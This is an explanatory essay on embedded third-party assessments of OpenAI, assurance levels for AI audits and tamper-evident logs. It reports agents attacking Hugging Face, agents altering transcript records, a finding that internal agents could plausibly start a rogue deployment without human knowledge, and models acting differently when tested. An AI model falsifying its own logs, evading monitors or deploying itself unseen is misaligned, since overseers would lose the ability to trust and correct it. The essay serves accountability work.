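Mother Jones fairly described the inquiry as "not exactly a complete study", though the investigators themselves called it brief and explained its limits at length. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including into the causes of an agent's misbehaviour, could take weeks or months. The six days were still valuable because the investigators learned facts that no outsider could have gathered, and they told readers how much of the evidence they had been able to check.

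### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will study training data, reward records, flagged behaviour and intermediate versions of models.

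METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it has more freedom than the August investigators had. However, OpenAI said in a footnote that the work was less extensive than what METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate study of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

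Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right, based on the published description. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

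OpenAI's terms changed considerably between June and November.

| | METR's test, June | On-site inquiry, August | Assessors inside OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff to question? | OpenAI answered a written questionnaire | The investigators asked to speak to staff working on the incident | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may question, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Who chooses the records? | OpenAI supplied versions of the model | OpenAI supplied records, and the investigators could request more | OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope, and METR sets priorities within one training run |
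| Who pays? | METR took no payment | The investigators took no payment but used OpenAI's computing credits | METR takes no payment for its assessments |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI had to approve METR's post | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Apollo writes its own reports, but OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |

Apollo's right to publish is stronger than METR's was in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These reasons are broad, and an assessor who has not seen a record will struggle to argue that the company should have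 supplied it.

The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored an alarm, OpenAI can confirm the story or decline to, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. A formal confirmation is better evidence than an informal remark, and it is harder for the company to deny later. But the rule also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report when no other record supports it.

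Critics focused on the difference between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, told NPR that only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of an assessor's team.

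OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to meet other employees. The restrictions are reasonable for a first trial, since assessors will see unreleased models and trade secrets, but they apply to the evidence an assessor would most need if something had gone wrong. An assessor who meets only approved researchers and reads no internal messages could easily miss an exchange like the one in June, when on-call staff advised that a test could continue despite an alert.

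Assessors who come by invitation also can't force a company to hand anything over. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, as saying that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit. Unlike the four assessors, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant records.

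### Four levels of assurance

An assessment titled "independent" may be a short test or a deep investigation. To help readers tell these apart, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have more access and take less on trust.

| Level | Evidence | What auditors can judge | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
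| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider evidence, with fewer untested assumptions | The company's systems, procedures and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
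| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose serious deception | Whether the company has materially deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include the internal workings of models, training records, interviews with staff, minutes of decisions and records of how the company divided its computing power among projects. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a test of one part can support a false conclusion about the rest. For example, customers got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with filters against hacking requests, but OpenAI had turned these filters off for the tests during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An assessor who tested only the public version could have correctly reported that the filters worked but missed the danger inside the company.

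The August inquiry and OpenAI's new programme seem to fall between the first two levels. The assessors see training records and internal use, which is more than an ordinary product test provides. But each examines a narrow set of claims, and OpenAI still chooses or approves much of the evidence. If all four produce good reports, readers will learn about several parts of the company but will not get an audit of the whole.

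Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For instance, METR's study of one training run would not be good evidence about a later run with different rewards. Periodic deep audits would cover matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and a new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

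The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments or developers adopted the paper's advice. Their experience makes them well placed to describe what auditors need, but other people should decide how much auditing to require. The paper also recommends a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation.

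### Dependence on the developer

An assessor that relies on a company for access or income has a reason to avoid offending it, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Refusing fees removes only part of the problem. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credits. It could not do this work without access, so a company could put pressure on it by not inviting it back.

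An assessor may want to please the companies that give it access, but it also needs a reputation for honesty, and working with several companies makes it less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents used inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An assessor that only wanted to please these companies would probably not publish that. But one critical report can't show whether the assessor chose not to pursue other problems.

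Rules on conflicts of interest would help more. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that all companies use standard terms so that none can shop for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and its auditor. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Even with these rules, developers would still decide which assessors to invite.

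A second objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Assessors can partly address this by also studying records of ordinary use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

### What would make an assessor an independent source?

An assessor should be able to choose records at random from a complete list. Suppose a developer's agents carried out 10,000 internal tasks and broke the rules in 100 of them. If the developer picks 300 records for the assessor, it can easily pick 300 without violations. If the assessor picks 300 at random, the chance of including at least one violation is about 95 percent. Only the random sample would let the assessor infer much about the other records.

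The assessor could check whether the list is complete by comparing it with the data centre's logs of chip use, but might not notice if a small task were missing.

The assessor must then know that nobody changed the records after the event. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable with a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. If someone changes even one letter of the file, the fingerprint will almost certainly be different. Write *xₙ* for the *n*th entry in the log, *hₙ* for its fingerprint and *H* for the hash function. The computer calculates

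*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *xₙ*).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. If someone later alters entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries, fingerprints 40 to 1,000 will all change. The developer could recalculate them to hide the alteration, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The assessor can later recalculate the fingerprints from the log and compare them with the ones the outsider kept. The copies of the colonial slave registers kept in London gave similar protection, but nobody can read a log's contents from a fingerprint, so the developer can send it without giving away trade secrets.

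This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. OpenAI's agents altered how the transcripts recorded some commands and results, and a chain of fingerprints would have preserved the false versions. The developer therefore also needs to record the agents' actions on a computer the agents cannot reach. An assessor could test this by having an agent perform a known series of actions and checking whether the log matches.

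All large developers could pay into a common pool for assessments under a fixed rule, and a public body could appoint the assessors and pay them from the pool. A developer then could not reward a friendly assessor with another contract or replace one who wrote a critical report. However, the Gujarat trial did not test pooled funding on its own.

The pool would have to pay for computing as well as salaries. The August inquiry used about $67,000 of credits per day. At that rate, a team would need more than $5 million for 80 working days, or roughly four months. A typical assessment might use much less, but an assessor that relies on free credits from the developer will have to limit its work if the developer provides fewer of them. An assessor with its own budget could also run a different company's model on secure computers to read the transcripts, so that a model isn't used to check itself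 for misconduct.

Finally, an assessor needs a right to publish by a fixed date. The developer should have time to correct factual errors and to ask the assessor to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If the two disagree, someone other than the developer should decide. Apollo's terms already allow it to say when a redaction weakens a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could judge whether the redactions protected trade secrets or only spared the developer embarrassment, and could ask the assessor what else it had wanted to see.
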